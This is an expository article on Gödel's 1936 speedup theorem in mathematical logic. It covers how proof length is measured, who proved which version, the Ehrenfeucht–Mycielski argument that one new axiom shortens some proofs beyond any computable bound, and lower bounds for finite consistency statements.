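# Gödel's speedup theorem: how stronger formal systems shorten proofs

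## Formal proofs, their length, and what Gödel claimed in 1936

Gödel's speedup theorem is a result in mathematical logic about how long proofs have to be. It compares two systems of axioms for arithmetic, one stronger than the other. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that the stronger system proves some sentences that the weaker one cannot. The speedup theorem concerns the sentences that both systems prove. Some of these have a short proof in the stronger system but only enormously long proofs in the weaker one, and no computer program can calculate a limit on the length of the long proof from the length of the short one. Gödel (1906–1978), an Austrian-born logician, announced this in 1936 in a two-page note that gave no proof. Other logicians proved several versions between 1952 and 1994, which differ mainly in what they count as the length of a proof.

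The theorem makes sense only if the length of a proof is a definite number. The proofs that mathematicians print have no definite length because they can leave out steps, which formal logic doesn't allow. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who complained in 1893 that one can easily make a proof look short on paper by skipping links in the chain of inference.

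### Theories, proofs and the ladder of arithmetics

A theory, or formal system, consists of axioms, which are formulas in a fixed artificial language, and rules of inference, which derive new formulas from formulas of certain shapes. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B ("if A then B"). A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) treats this as the one property that every formalization of proof must have. He also asks that the running time of the check stay below some fixed power of the length of the text.

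The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, the usual logical signs, and variables that range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms fix how the operations behave, for instance x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The rest are instances of induction. The induction axiom for a formula φ(x) is that if φ holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many such axioms, but a computer can check whether a given formula is one of them.

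PA is a first-order theory, so its variables range only over numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers and the principle of comprehension, by which every formula φ(x) determines the set of exactly those numbers for which φ holds. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers, and higher orders continue in the same way. Buss writes Z_i for arithmetic of order i + 1, so Z_0 is PA, Z_1 is second-order arithmetic and Z_2 is third-order arithmetic. Every proof in Z_i is also a proof in Z_{i+1}, so a theorem's shortest proof in Z_{i+1} is never longer than its shortest proof in Z_i.

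Moving from Z_i to Z_{i+1} makes it possible to define truth for the sentences of Z_i. In Z_{i+1} one can then prove that the axioms of Z_i are true and that its rules preserve truth, and conclude that no proof in Z_i ends in a contradiction. Z_{i+1} therefore proves Con(Z_i), the arithmetical sentence expressing the consistency of Z_i.

### Computability and the incompleteness theorems

A function f from numbers to numbers is computable (older texts say "recursive") if some program, given any n and unlimited time and memory, eventually stops with the answer f(n). The functions n² and 2^n are computable. The tower of height n, a stack of n twos in which each two is the exponent of the one below, is also computable, as are functions that grow far faster. A bound that no computable function provides is therefore very weak, much weaker than "exponential" or "astronomical" would suggest.

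A yes-or-no question about numbers or texts is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Whether a sentence is a theorem of PA is also undecidable. A program can list all the theorems by writing out every possible text in order of length and keeping the ones that are proofs. But a sentence that hasn't appeared yet may appear later or never, and no program can tell which for every sentence.

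Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, show in a few lines that no computable function of a sentence's length limits the length of its shortest proof in PA. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols. Then a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by computing f of the sentence's length, writing out the finitely many texts shorter than the result, and checking whether one of them proves the sentence. Since no program can decide this, no such f exists. The argument also applies to the usual axioms of set theory, and to any consistent theory with a computer-checkable notion of proof and enough arithmetic. It fails for Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition without multiplication, because that theory is decidable. Calude and Staiger compare a proof with the sentence it proves,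 whereas a speedup theorem compares two proofs of the same sentence in different theories, which takes a further idea.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any theory T that is consistent (no proof in T ends in a contradiction), has axioms that a computer can recognize, and includes a modest amount of arithmetic. For any such T, some sentence in the language of T has neither a proof nor a refutation in T. Gödel coded texts as numbers, so that "φ has a proof in T" becomes an arithmetical sentence, Pr_T(φ). He then built a sentence G for which T proves that G holds exactly when Pr_T(G) fails, so G is in effect the claim that G has no proof in T. If T proved G, a finite calculation could check the proof. T could reproduce that calculation and so prove Pr_T(G), which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true. Showing that T also does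 not refute G takes an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption by changing the sentence.

Let Con(T) be the formal statement that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains PA, then T does not prove Con(T). The argument just given, "if T is consistent then G has no proof in T", is elementary enough to carry out inside T. So T proves that Con(T) implies G, and a proof of Con(T) in T would yield a proof of G, which does not exist. Each step up the ladder therefore adds a theorem, since Z_{i+1} proves Con(Z_i) and Z_i does not.

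### Symbols and steps

The size of a proof is the number of symbols in it, written in a fixed finite alphabet. The number of steps is the number of formulas, or lines, however long each formula is. Each line has at least one symbol, so the size is never smaller than the number of steps. In the other direction things are much looser, and three lines are enough to show it. Take a calculus in which every equation t = t is an axiom, and in which every formula of the form "φ(t) → there is an x with φ(x)" is an axiom too. Here t may be any term, that is, any expression that names a number. Then the following is a proof:

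1. t = t
2. t = t → ∃x (x = x)
3. ∃x (x = x)

The last line, that something equals itself, follows from the first two by modus ponens. If t is the symbol 0, the whole proof has about twenty symbols. If t is the numeral for one million, written as a 0 with a million S's in front, the proof has about four million symbols and still three steps. The large t is unnecessary here, since the sentence also has the short proof. For other sentences it's much harder to tell whether large terms in the middle of a proof are avoidable, and the number of steps alone doesn't show whether a proof contains them.

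Krajíček and Pudlák showed in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that, in logic without function symbols, one can bound the size of a proof reasonably well from its number of lines. Function symbols build large terms out of small ones. Once the language has them, formulas in a proof may contain large terms, and bounds become hard to find. This difficulty arises for arithmetic in its usual form, which has the function symbols S, + and ·.

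The second difference between counting symbols and counting steps matters more for the history. Only finitely many texts have at most n symbols, so a computer can list all the proofs within that limit and check what they prove. But infinitely many proofs have at most n steps, because a line can be any length. The procedure in Calude and Staiger's argument tries every proof up to a limit, so it works when length is measured in symbols but not when it is measured in steps.

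Both measures depend on the choice of axioms and rules. Two lists of axioms may have the same consequences but different shortest proofs, which is why Pudlák prefers to speak of an axiomatization where others say "theory". The crudest way to shorten the proof of a hard theorem is to adopt the theorem as an axiom, which gives it a one-line proof. As a less crude example, Buss mentions formalizations of PA in which every true equation for the sum or product of two particular numbers is an axiom. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers then takes a single step, whereas a proof from the ordinary axioms has to work out the product.

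Pudlák notes that any proof system whose language has "if ... then" has a counterpart that uses modus ponens as its only rule, has axioms that a computer can recognize quickly, and has proofs of about the same size. We therefore learn very little about a system from the fact that it has axioms and modus ponens. Logicians who want results about length usually restrict themselves to schematic systems, which have finitely many rules and in which every axiom comes from filling in one of finitely many patterns.

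Proof size differs only mildly among the calculi in common use. Textbooks contain Hilbert-style calculi, with many axioms and few rules, and Gentzen's sequent calculus, with one kind of axiom and many rules. Some calculi arrange a proof as a list, where a proved line can be reused, and others as a tree, where each use of a line needs its own derivation. The obvious conversion from list to tree can increase the size exponentially, but Pudlák shows that a cleverer conversion avoids this in a Hilbert-style calculus. He concludes that the most common systems are polynomially equivalent: for any two of them there is a polynomial p such that a proof of size n in one has a counterpart of size at most p(n) in the other. The important exception is calculi without the cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in the theorem. Removing this rule can increase proof size far beyond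 any polynomial bound.

Researchers usually ignore polynomial differences, as algorithm researchers do, because the gaps that interest them are much larger. Ignoring these differences is strictly harmless for the gap Gödel described, as a short calculation will show once the terms are defined.

### Kinds of speedup

Let T be the weaker theory and U the stronger one. For a sentence φ provable in both, L_T(φ) and L_U(φ) are the lengths of its shortest proofs in T and U, in whichever measure is under discussion. Speedup means that theorems of T have much shorter proofs in U.

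For a given function f, the theory U has speedup by f over T if infinitely many theorems φ of T satisfy

L_T(φ) > f(L_U(φ)).

If f(n) = 2^n, then infinitely many theorems have a proof in U of some length n, while every proof of the same theorem in T is longer than 2^n.

Super-recursive speedup is the same thing for all computable functions:

for every computable f there is a theorem φ of T with L_T(φ) > f(L_U(φ)).

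The order of the quantifiers is essential. The function comes first, and the theorem may depend on it. If the order were reversed, a single theorem φ would have to beat every computable f. This is impossible because the shortest proof of φ in T has some definite length N, and the constant function with value N is computable and bounds that length. So "super-recursively long" describes the proofs of an infinite family of theorems, not the proof of any individual theorem.

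The definition requires only one theorem for each computable function, but it implies that there are infinitely many. Suppose that for some f only finitely many theorems worked, and let M be the length of the longest of their shortest proofs in T. The function f(n) + M is also computable, so some theorem φ satisfies L_T(φ) > f(L_U(φ)) + M. This φ also works for f, but its shortest proof in T is longer than M, so it is not among the finitely many, which is a contradiction.

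Super-recursive speedup for size also survives a change of calculus if translating a proof of length n in either direction, in T or in U, gives a proof of length at most p(n), where p is a polynomial. Given a computable function f, we can assume that both p and f are increasing, since replacing f by a larger computable function only makes the task harder. Speedup in the old calculus, applied to the computable function p(f(p(n))), gives a theorem φ whose shortest old proof in T is longer than p(f(p(n))), where n is the length of its shortest old proof in U. In the new calculus, φ has a proof in U of length at most p(n). If it also had a new proof in T of length at most f(p(n)), translating that proof back would give an old proof in T of length at most p(f(p(n))), which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any increasing computable bound in place of p. It applies to size, however,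 and a translation that bounds the growth in size need not bound the growth in the number of steps under every choice of axioms.

Unbounded speedup is a stronger property. It holds if there is a fixed number k and an infinite list of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... such that every φ_j has a proof of at most k steps in U, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove each of them in T. The speedup then exceeds every function f, computable or not. Let M be the largest of f(0), f(1), ..., f(k). Some φ_j needs more than M steps in T but at most k in U, so L_T(φ_j) > M ≥ f(L_U(φ_j)).

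When proof length is measured in symbols, however, a bounding function always exists. Only finitely many proofs have at most n symbols, so only finitely many theorems φ of T have proofs of that size in U. We can therefore define g(n) as the greatest value of L_T(φ) among these theorems. Super-recursive speedup in size means that no computable function stays above g.

### The note of 1936

Gödel presented his result to Karl Menger's mathematical colloquium in Vienna in June 1935. It appeared the next year in the colloquium's proceedings, on pages 23 and 24, as "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs", 1936a). The first volume of Gödel's *Collected Works* (1986) reprints the German text opposite an English translation by Stefan Bauer-Mengelberg and Jean van Heijenoort, with an introduction by Rohit Parikh.

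The note defines the length of a proof as the number of formulas in it, so Gödel was counting steps. He then considers the systems of first, second, third and higher order over the natural numbers, which he calls S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on, and which correspond to the ladder Z_0, Z_1, Z_2. As he remarks, each system proves sentences that the one before it does not. His new claim is that, for every function f computable in S_i, there are infinitely many sentences provable in both S_i and S_{i+1} whose shortest proof in S_i has more than f(n) steps, where n is the number of steps in their shortest proof in S_{i+1}. Moving to the next order therefore makes new sentences provable and also greatly shortens the proofs of infinitely many sentences that were already provable.

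This is super-recursive speedup of each Z_{i+1} over Z_i, measured in steps. Gödel defined a function f to be "computable in S_i" if, for each number m, S_i proves the correct equation f(m) = n for some particular number n. At first sight, a stronger system might compute more functions because it proves more equations, and the theorem would then be about a different class of functions for each system.

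In a remark added while the note was in press, Gödel observed that a function computable in any of the systems S_i, or even in a system of transfinite order, is already computable in S_1. Computability is in this sense absolute, whereas provability and definability depend on the system. In modern terms, if a consistent system proves the right equation for each m, a program can find f(m) by listing the system's proofs until an equation for f(m) appears. Conversely, when a program stops with an answer, the record of its run is a finite text that first-order arithmetic (S_1) can verify line by line. Gödel's speedup claim can therefore be read as a claim about all computable functions in the modern sense, and later writers read it that way.

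Historians of computability have taken an interest in the remark itself, since it dates from the period when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing were publishing their definitions of a computable function. The theorem attracted less attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* mentions the note in half a sentence, in a list with papers on the decision problem and on projective geometry. Calude and Staiger write that mathematicians "re-discovered" it after its translation into English, citing the 1986 translation. An earlier translation, by the logician Martin Davis, appeared in the anthology *The Undecidable* in 1965. That date fits better, because important work on the theorem was published in 1971 and 1973.

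Gödel never published a proof of the theorem, and he did not indicate in the note how one would go. Buss (1994) supplied one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* and called it the "first publicly known proof", which leaves open whether Gödel had one of his own. A natural guess is that Gödel had in mind a variant of his self-referential sentence of 1931, one stating that it has no *short* proof. Such sentences play a part in one of Buss's two proofs. But the details are hard when length is measured in steps, for the reason the three-line example shows, and Gödel did not explain in the note how he meant to handle them.

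Gödel certainly knew that a proof's length could also be measured in symbols. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a given formula of first-order logic has a proof of length n, and he specified that length meant the number of symbols. The choice matters for that question because counting symbols leaves the machine only finitely many candidates to try.

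### Who proved which version

"Gödel's speedup theorem" now refers to several theorems, so its meaning depends on which measure of proof length is used and how the theories are formalized. The attributions below follow Buss's talk and the abstract of his 1994 paper.

- **1952.** Andrzej Mostowski, in his book *Sentences Undecidable in Formalized Arithmetic*, proved the theorem with length measured in symbols.
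- **1971.** Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, in the two-page paper "Abbreviating Proofs by Adding New Axioms", also proved it for symbols, by an argument that adds a single new axiom to a theory.
- **1973.** Rohit Parikh proved it for steps, but only for languages whose function symbols are all unary, that is, take one input. The successor sign S qualifies. Addition and multiplication take two inputs, so such a language has to express them as relations ("z is the sum of x and y") and cannot build terms with them.
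- **1989.** Jan Krajíček proved it for steps as well, under the same restriction on function symbols.
- **1994.** Buss proved Gödel's own claim, for steps, in Hilbert-style calculi with + and · as function symbols and for a wide class of other formalizations. He obtained unbounded speedup, which is more than Gödel had stated.

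## Why one new axiom shortens some proofs beyond every computable bound

Calude and Staiger's argument shows that no computable function of a sentence's length limits the length of its shortest proof, where length means size. If the proofs of some family of sentences in the stronger theory were never much longer than the sentences themselves, the length of the sentence could stand in for the length of the short proof, and a speedup theorem would follow. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, found that a single new axiom is enough to produce such a family.

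Let T be a theory and α a sentence in its language. Write T + α for the theory that has α as one more axiom, and T + ¬α for the theory that has the negation of α instead. The theorem is:

If T + ¬α is undecidable, then for every computable function f there is a theorem ψ of T with L_T(ψ) > f(L_{T+α}(ψ)).

This is super-recursive speedup of T + α over T. The long proofs come from T + ¬α, which is why the hypothesis concerns that theory even though nobody who wants to adopt α has any use for it.

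### The proof

Pudlák calls this a very strong result with a very simple proof. The version below fills in the steps he leaves to the reader.

1. T + ¬α proves a sentence φ exactly when T proves "α or φ" (in symbols, α ∨ φ). If T proves α ∨ φ, then adding ¬α rules out the first half and leaves φ. In the other direction, any proof of φ that uses ¬α as an axiom converts into a proof in T of ¬α → φ, which is equivalent to α ∨ φ. Logicians call this conversion the deduction theorem.

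2. In T + α, the sentence α ∨ φ has a short proof whatever φ may be. The first line is α, which is now an axiom. The second is α → (α ∨ φ), which is a logical axiom in the usual calculi. The third is α ∨ φ, by modus ponens. If α has a symbols and φ has p symbols, the three lines together have 4a + 2p symbols, plus a few connectives and brackets. Since α stays fixed while φ varies, the size is 2p + k for some constant k.

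3. Suppose now that the theorem is false, so that some computable f satisfies L_T(ψ) ≤ f(L_{T+α}(ψ)) for every theorem ψ of T. We can assume that f is increasing, since a larger bound is still a bound. Then whenever T proves α ∨ φ, it has a proof of at most f(2p + k) symbols.

4. A program could then decide T + ¬α. Given φ, it counts the symbols, computes f(2p + k), writes out every text up to that size and checks whether any of them is a proof of α ∨ φ in T. If one is, then T + ¬α proves φ, by step 1. If none is, then T does not prove α ∨ φ at all, and T + ¬α does not prove φ. But T + ¬α is undecidable, so no such program exists, and neither does f.

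When T is PA and α is Con(PA), the sentences in question have the form "PA is consistent, or φ", where φ follows from the axioms of PA together with the false assumption that PA is inconsistent. With Con(PA) as an axiom, the sentence follows immediately from its first half, and the proof doesn't need to deduce φ. PA cannot prove the first half, so its proof must contain, in some form, a deduction of φ from the inconsistency of PA. Calude and Staiger's argument also applies to PA + ¬Con(PA), so no computable function of φ's length bounds the length of that deduction.

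### Every stronger theory has the speedup

Pudlák draws a corollary that removes the special hypothesis. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, consists of seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and has no induction at all. Weak as it is, Q is essentially undecidable, which means that every consistent theory containing it is undecidable. The corollary states that if T contains Q and a computer can recognize the axioms of T, then every proper extension of T in the same language has super-recursive speedup over T. (A proper extension proves everything that T proves and something more.)

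To derive it, let U be the extension and choose a sentence α that U proves and T does not. The theory T + ¬α is consistent, because otherwise T would prove α. It also contains Q, so it is undecidable. α may not be an axiom of U, but U has a proof of it, with d symbols. Replacing the first line in step 2 with this proof gives a proof of α ∨ φ in U with at most 2p + k + d symbols. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

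U can also have a richer language than T, as long as it proves a new sentence in the language of T. Gödel's systems Z_i meet this condition because Con(Z_i) is a sentence of first-order arithmetic that Z_{i+1} proves and Z_i does not. Z_{i+1} therefore has super-recursive speedup over Z_i. Gödel made the same claim in 1936, but he measured proof length in steps, and the exhaustive search that ends the proof doesn't work for that measure.

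The proof uses each of its hypotheses in one place only, which makes it easy to see what each one is for.

A computer has to be able to check the proofs of T, because the program in step 4 searches through them. The program never searches through the proofs of U, so the axioms of U don't have to be ones that a program can list. For example, U could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, although no program can list those sentences. Each true sentence would then be its own one-line proof, and for true theories T the speedup theorem would be the same as Calude and Staiger's result.

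The new axiom α must be one that T does not already prove. If T has a proof of α with d symbols, then putting that proof at the start of any proof in T + α gives a proof in T, so adding α as an axiom shortens any proof by at most d symbols.

The sentence α must belong to the language of T, because T has to prove a disjunction that contains α. Some extensions add new vocabulary but prove no new sentences in the old language. These conservative extensions have no suitable α, so their speedups need a different argument.

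The argument uses Robinson arithmetic only to ensure that T + ¬α is undecidable, and the speedup requires this condition. If T + ¬α were decidable, a program could take any n and list the finitely many sentences that have proofs of at most n symbols in T + α. T proves such a sentence exactly when T + ¬α also proves it, because either α or ¬α holds, so the program could decide which of the sentences T proves. It could then search for a proof in T of each of these, and the length of the longest proof found would be a computable bound on the proof lengths needed in T. So when computers can check the proofs of T, T + α has super-recursive speedup over T exactly when T + ¬α is undecidable.

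Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, applies nearly the same calculation to a question mathematicians often ask, which is whether a proof needs a particular axiom. If T + ¬α is undecidable, no program can take an arbitrary proof in T + α and determine whether T alone proves the same theorem. Such a program would yield a computable bound on the speedup, by the search just described, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem rules out any such bound.

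Carl's first example compares ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, with ZFC, which adds that axiom. No program can tell which theorems of ZFC are already theorems of ZF. His next example adds a large cardinal axiom to ZFC. Such an axiom asserts the existence of an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one. If the axiom is consistent with ZFC, no program can tell which theorems of the stronger system are already theorems of ZFC. His last example is induction in PA. Logicians grade the induction axioms by the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is" in the formula, and no program can compute, for each theorem of PA, the lowest grade of induction that suffices to prove it. Carl says these results follow easily from the 1971 theorem, though as far as he knew nobody had written them down.

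### An exponential gap, checked by computer

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, verified the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every inference in a proof written in its formal language. They illustrate it with the function f(x) = 2^(x+1). For this f there is a theorem ψ of T with

L_T(ψ) > 2^(L_{T+α}(ψ) + 1).

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

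L_{T+α}(ψ) < log₂ L_T(ψ) − 1,

so the new axiom brings the proof down to less than the logarithm of its former length. If the short proof had 100 symbols, the shortest proof in T would have more than 2^101, or about 2.5 × 10^30. The extra 1 in the exponent allows for rounding, since the logarithm in the Lean statement rounds down to a whole number. By the standards of the theorem this is a very mild choice of f. The tower function is equally admissible, and so is anything else that a program can compute.

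Saitou and Noguchi measure a proof by its Gödel number, the natural number that codes it, rather than by its symbol count. They take the smallest Gödel number of any proof of ψ as the measure of length. In their coding, a text of n characters gets a number of roughly 2^n. Suppose that the shortest proofs of ψ by this measure have m characters in T and n characters in T + α. The inequality between the codes then becomes roughly 2^m > 2^(2^n + 1), so m exceeds 2^n + 1, and the gap is exponential in characters as well. The choice of measure matters more for slowly growing functions. For example, squaring the Gödel number only doubles the number of characters. But the full theorem covers all computable functions, so it still holds if the measure or the calculus changes. Saitou and Noguchi concede that one may question the Gödel number as a measure of a proof's complexity.

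They verified two versions. The general version applies to any theory T with checkable proofs, arithmetical or not, and assumes that T + ¬α is undecidable. The arithmetical version instead assumes that T contains IΣ1, the fragment of PA that allows induction only for Σ1 formulas, and that T does not prove α. This version is somewhat narrower than Pudlák's corollary, which needs only Q.

The stronger base is needed for the undecidability result that the theorem uses. Saitou and Noguchi first verified undecidability for theories that contain a very weak arithmetic and prove no false Σ1 sentence. That version is not enough here, because T + ¬α may prove false Σ1 sentences even when T proves only truths. For instance, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. They therefore verified a second version, which assumes only that the theory is consistent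 and requires IΣ1. The speedup argument itself is short, and most of the work in a full formal proof goes into the undecidability theorem, which involves coding formulas and proofs as numbers.

### What the theorem does not provide

The proof is by contradiction, so it shows that a suitable ψ exists for each f but doesn't construct one. In principle, a program can find one by taking a sentence with a proof of n symbols in T + α, checking that no text of up to f(n) symbols proves it in T, and then searching for a longer proof in T, while trying other sentences in parallel. For f(x) = 2^(x+1) and n = 100, it would have to check every text of up to 2^101 symbols. The theorem also doesn't specify how large n must be for such a ψ to exist.

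A cleverer proof could give explicit sentences, but no single explicit list works for every computable f. Suppose a program lists theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... of T in order of increasing length. Given n, a second program can find the ones that have a proof of at most n symbols in the stronger theory. There are only finitely many, since no sentence is longer than its proof. The program can then search for a proof of each in T, and every search succeeds because they are all theorems of T. The size of the largest proof found is a computable bound for the whole list. An explicit list can therefore exceed a computable function chosen in advance, but a faster-growing function requires a new list. The finite consistency statements are an example. Pudlák notes that they are explicit, but that they give a smaller speedup than Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem and require an extension that proves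 Con(T).

A new axiom does not shorten every proof. A proof ends with the theorem it proves, so it is at least as long as the theorem, and many theorems already have proofs in T close to this minimum length. For example, an axiom of T is a proof of itself.

In practice, extra axioms can lengthen the proofs that automatic provers find. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff* (2015) describes an experiment that ran two provers, APROS and Prover9, on random theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers. The experimenters then added other random valid formulas as axioms and compared the lengths of the proofs. With the extra axioms, the provers seldom found shorter proofs and considerably more often found longer ones.

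An additional axiom cannot lengthen the *shortest* proof, so those longer proofs reflect how the provers search, not which proofs exist. The setting also differs greatly from that of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, because the added formulas were already provable and propositional logic is decidable, and either fact alone rules out super-recursive speedup. The experiment is still a useful warning against reading the 1971 theorem as practical advice, because a given search method may miss a short proof that exists.

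### Are the examples artificial?

The sentences the proof relies on all have the form "α or φ", and their short proofs establish only α. Calling this "shortening a proof" stretches the phrase a little. A mathematician who cares about φ learns nothing about φ from such a proof, and hardly anyone would ask whether PA is consistent *or* some unrelated φ holds. One could reasonably object that the theorem relies on a trick with disjunctions and has no bearing on the sentences people try to prove.

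This criticism misses what the theorem claims. A computable bound on the speedup would have to hold for all theorems of T, including disjunctions, so disjunctions are enough to refute it. Anyone who still hopes for a bound has to restrict it to a class A of more natural sentences, and the question is then which classes admit one.

*Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) establishes when there is a computable bound on how much a stronger theory shortens proofs. Let A be a class of theorems of T, and let U be a stronger theory with checkable proofs. Such a bound exists for the sentences in A exactly when some program can list a set of sentences that includes every theorem of U that T does not prove, but no member of A.

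Suppose there is such a list. Given any theorem of U, a program can search until it finds either a proof of the theorem in T or the theorem itself on the list. One of these must happen, and for members of A it is always the proof. Doing this for every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols in U, and taking the length of the longest proof found in T, gives a computable bound for A. Conversely, suppose that an increasing computable function f is a bound for A. Then a program can list all sentences that have, for some n, a proof of n symbols in U but no proof of up to f(n) symbols in T. This list contains every new theorem of U and no member of A.

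A class therefore escapes super-recursive speedup only if a mechanical procedure can separate it from the theorems that only the stronger theory proves, however natural the class looks. The complaint still holds in a narrower form, because the argument from disjunctions gives no reason to think that any particular theorem of ordinary mathematics has a much shorter proof in a stronger theory. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak proof systems.

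Pudlák would like to have lower bounds on proof length for real problems, but he explains that the speedup theorem makes them less informative than one would hope. His example is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which states that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it cannot quickly solve. Suppose someone showed that P ≠ NP has no proof of feasible length in ZF. Pudlák considered such a result extremely unlikely in the near future, but it would seem to explain why nobody has proved the conjecture. However, most people who accept ZF also consider the simple axiom Con(ZF) correct, and adding it makes the proofs of some ZF theorems far shorter. P ≠ NP could be one of those theorems, in which case the lower bound for ZF would explain very little.

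The theorem gives no reason to think that P ≠ NP is one of the statements whose proofs the new axiom shortens so much, and its examples look nothing like P ≠ NP. But a lower bound for ZF alone cannot exclude the possibility, and a new lower bound for ZF + Con(ZF) would leave the same doubt about the next axiom. Pudlák concludes that it makes more sense to study weak theories as well, and find out which theories are adequate for which problems, than to aim for lower bounds in the strongest theory available.

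## Explicit sentences whose proofs must be long

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument doesn't produce the sentences whose proofs it shows to be long. Gödel's self-referential technique does: it gives a sentence which states of itself that it has no *short* proof, where "short" can mean shorter than any number with a manageable definition. Take a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, and call it N. Let φ be the sentence "φ has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols". More exactly, φ is a sentence for which PA proves

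φ ↔ no text of fewer than N symbols is a proof of φ in PA.

The sentence φ is fairly short because a formula of modest length can define N through exponentiation. Writing out the digits of N, even in binary, would take more than 10^100 symbols.

If PA is consistent, then φ is true. Suppose φ were false. Then φ would have a proof in PA of fewer than N symbols. As with Gödel's sentence, checking this proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out in PA, so PA would prove that φ has a short proof, which amounts to proving ¬φ. PA would then prove both φ and ¬φ, so it would be inconsistent.

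So φ has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols. Unlike Gödel's original sentence, though, φ does have a proof in PA. Only finitely many texts have fewer than N symbols, and PA can prove by calculation that each one is not a proof of φ. Together these calculations form a proof of φ. If the alphabet has k symbols, there are roughly k^N texts to check, so this proof is exponentially longer than the lower bound of N symbols.

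PA + Con(PA) can prove φ without any search. The argument for the truth of φ used only the consistency of PA and some elementary facts about calculations, and PA can formalize all of it. PA therefore proves that Con(PA) implies φ, and with Con(PA) as an axiom, φ follows in one more step. The proof includes the definition of N but doesn't require counting up to N. Replacing the googolplex with any larger number whose definition is equally short leaves the proof about the same size.

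### Lower bounds for finite consistency statements

The googolplex sentence is interesting only for its proofs. A more natural example is Con_T(n), the finite consistency statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Pudlák admits that ordinary mathematicians would not find these statements interesting, but people who study the foundations of mathematics do, because each one is a finite piece of the claim that T is consistent.

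In Con_T(n), n is written as a binary numeral, a term that is built by repeated doubling and grows in size like log n. If n were written with the older numerals, as n copies of S followed by 0, the sentence alone would have more than n symbols, and a lower bound on the length of its proofs would be nearly trivial.

If T is consistent, Con_T(n) is true and T can prove it by checking every candidate proof. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (Joosten, 2006) puts the number of candidates at no more than 2^n, with length measured in binary symbols. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) of size polynomial in n. Friedman also proved a lower bound of n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

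The lower bound holds for every consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognize quickly. Buss gives a short proof sketch that repeats the googolplex argument while counting symbols. For a small number δ > 0, to be chosen later, let φ_n be the sentence "φ_n has no proof in T of at most n^δ symbols".

1. φ_n is true, for the same reason as before. So every proof of φ_n in T has more than n^δ symbols.

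2. Suppose φ_n were false. Some text of at most n^δ symbols would then prove φ_n. To prove in T that a given text of m symbols is a correct proof, one writes out the check line by line, and this takes about m^k symbols for some constant k. T would therefore have a proof of ¬φ_n with about n^(δk) symbols. Joining the two proofs gives a contradiction in T.

3. Choose δ smaller than 1/k. For large n, the contradiction in step 2 then has fewer than n symbols, so Con_T(n) rules it out. T can formalize this reasoning and so proves Con_T(n) → φ_n. The number n enters the proof only through its numeral, and Pudlák's estimate for the size of the proof is a fixed power of log n.

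4. Let ε be smaller than δ, and suppose that Con_T(n) had a proof in T of at most n^ε symbols. Adding the proof from step 3 would give a proof of φ_n with at most n^ε symbols plus a power of log n. For large n this is less than n^δ, which contradicts step 1.

In a full proof, most of the work is in step 2. Gödel needed only that T can verify a correct calculation. Friedman and Pudlák also needed the verification to have polynomial size, and the value of ε depends on how short the verification is. A cruder formalization gives a larger k and a weaker bound.

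The lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Con(T) states that Con_T(x) holds for every x. If T proved Con(T), substituting the numeral for n would give a proof of Con_T(n) whose size grows only like log n, which is eventually smaller than the lower bound n^ε. Pudlák remarks that this is not a natural way to prove Gödel's theorem, but he used similar estimates to show that S_2, a system of weak arithmetic, cannot prove a restricted form of consistency for its own fragment S_2^1. This ruled out one way of showing that the two systems differ.

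### A polynomial upper bound

Pudlák answered Friedman's question in 1986 by showing that for many theories T, including PA and the set theory ZF, Con_T(n) has a proof in T of size polynomial in n. Such a proof rules out a contradiction in about 2^n texts without checking them one at a time.

The usual way to show that a theory is consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. This argument can't be carried out in general for T within T itself, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of T defines truth for all the sentences of T. However, a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols. For any fixed n, T can express a partial truth definition, which defines truth for formulas whose connectives and quantifiers are nested to a depth of at most n.

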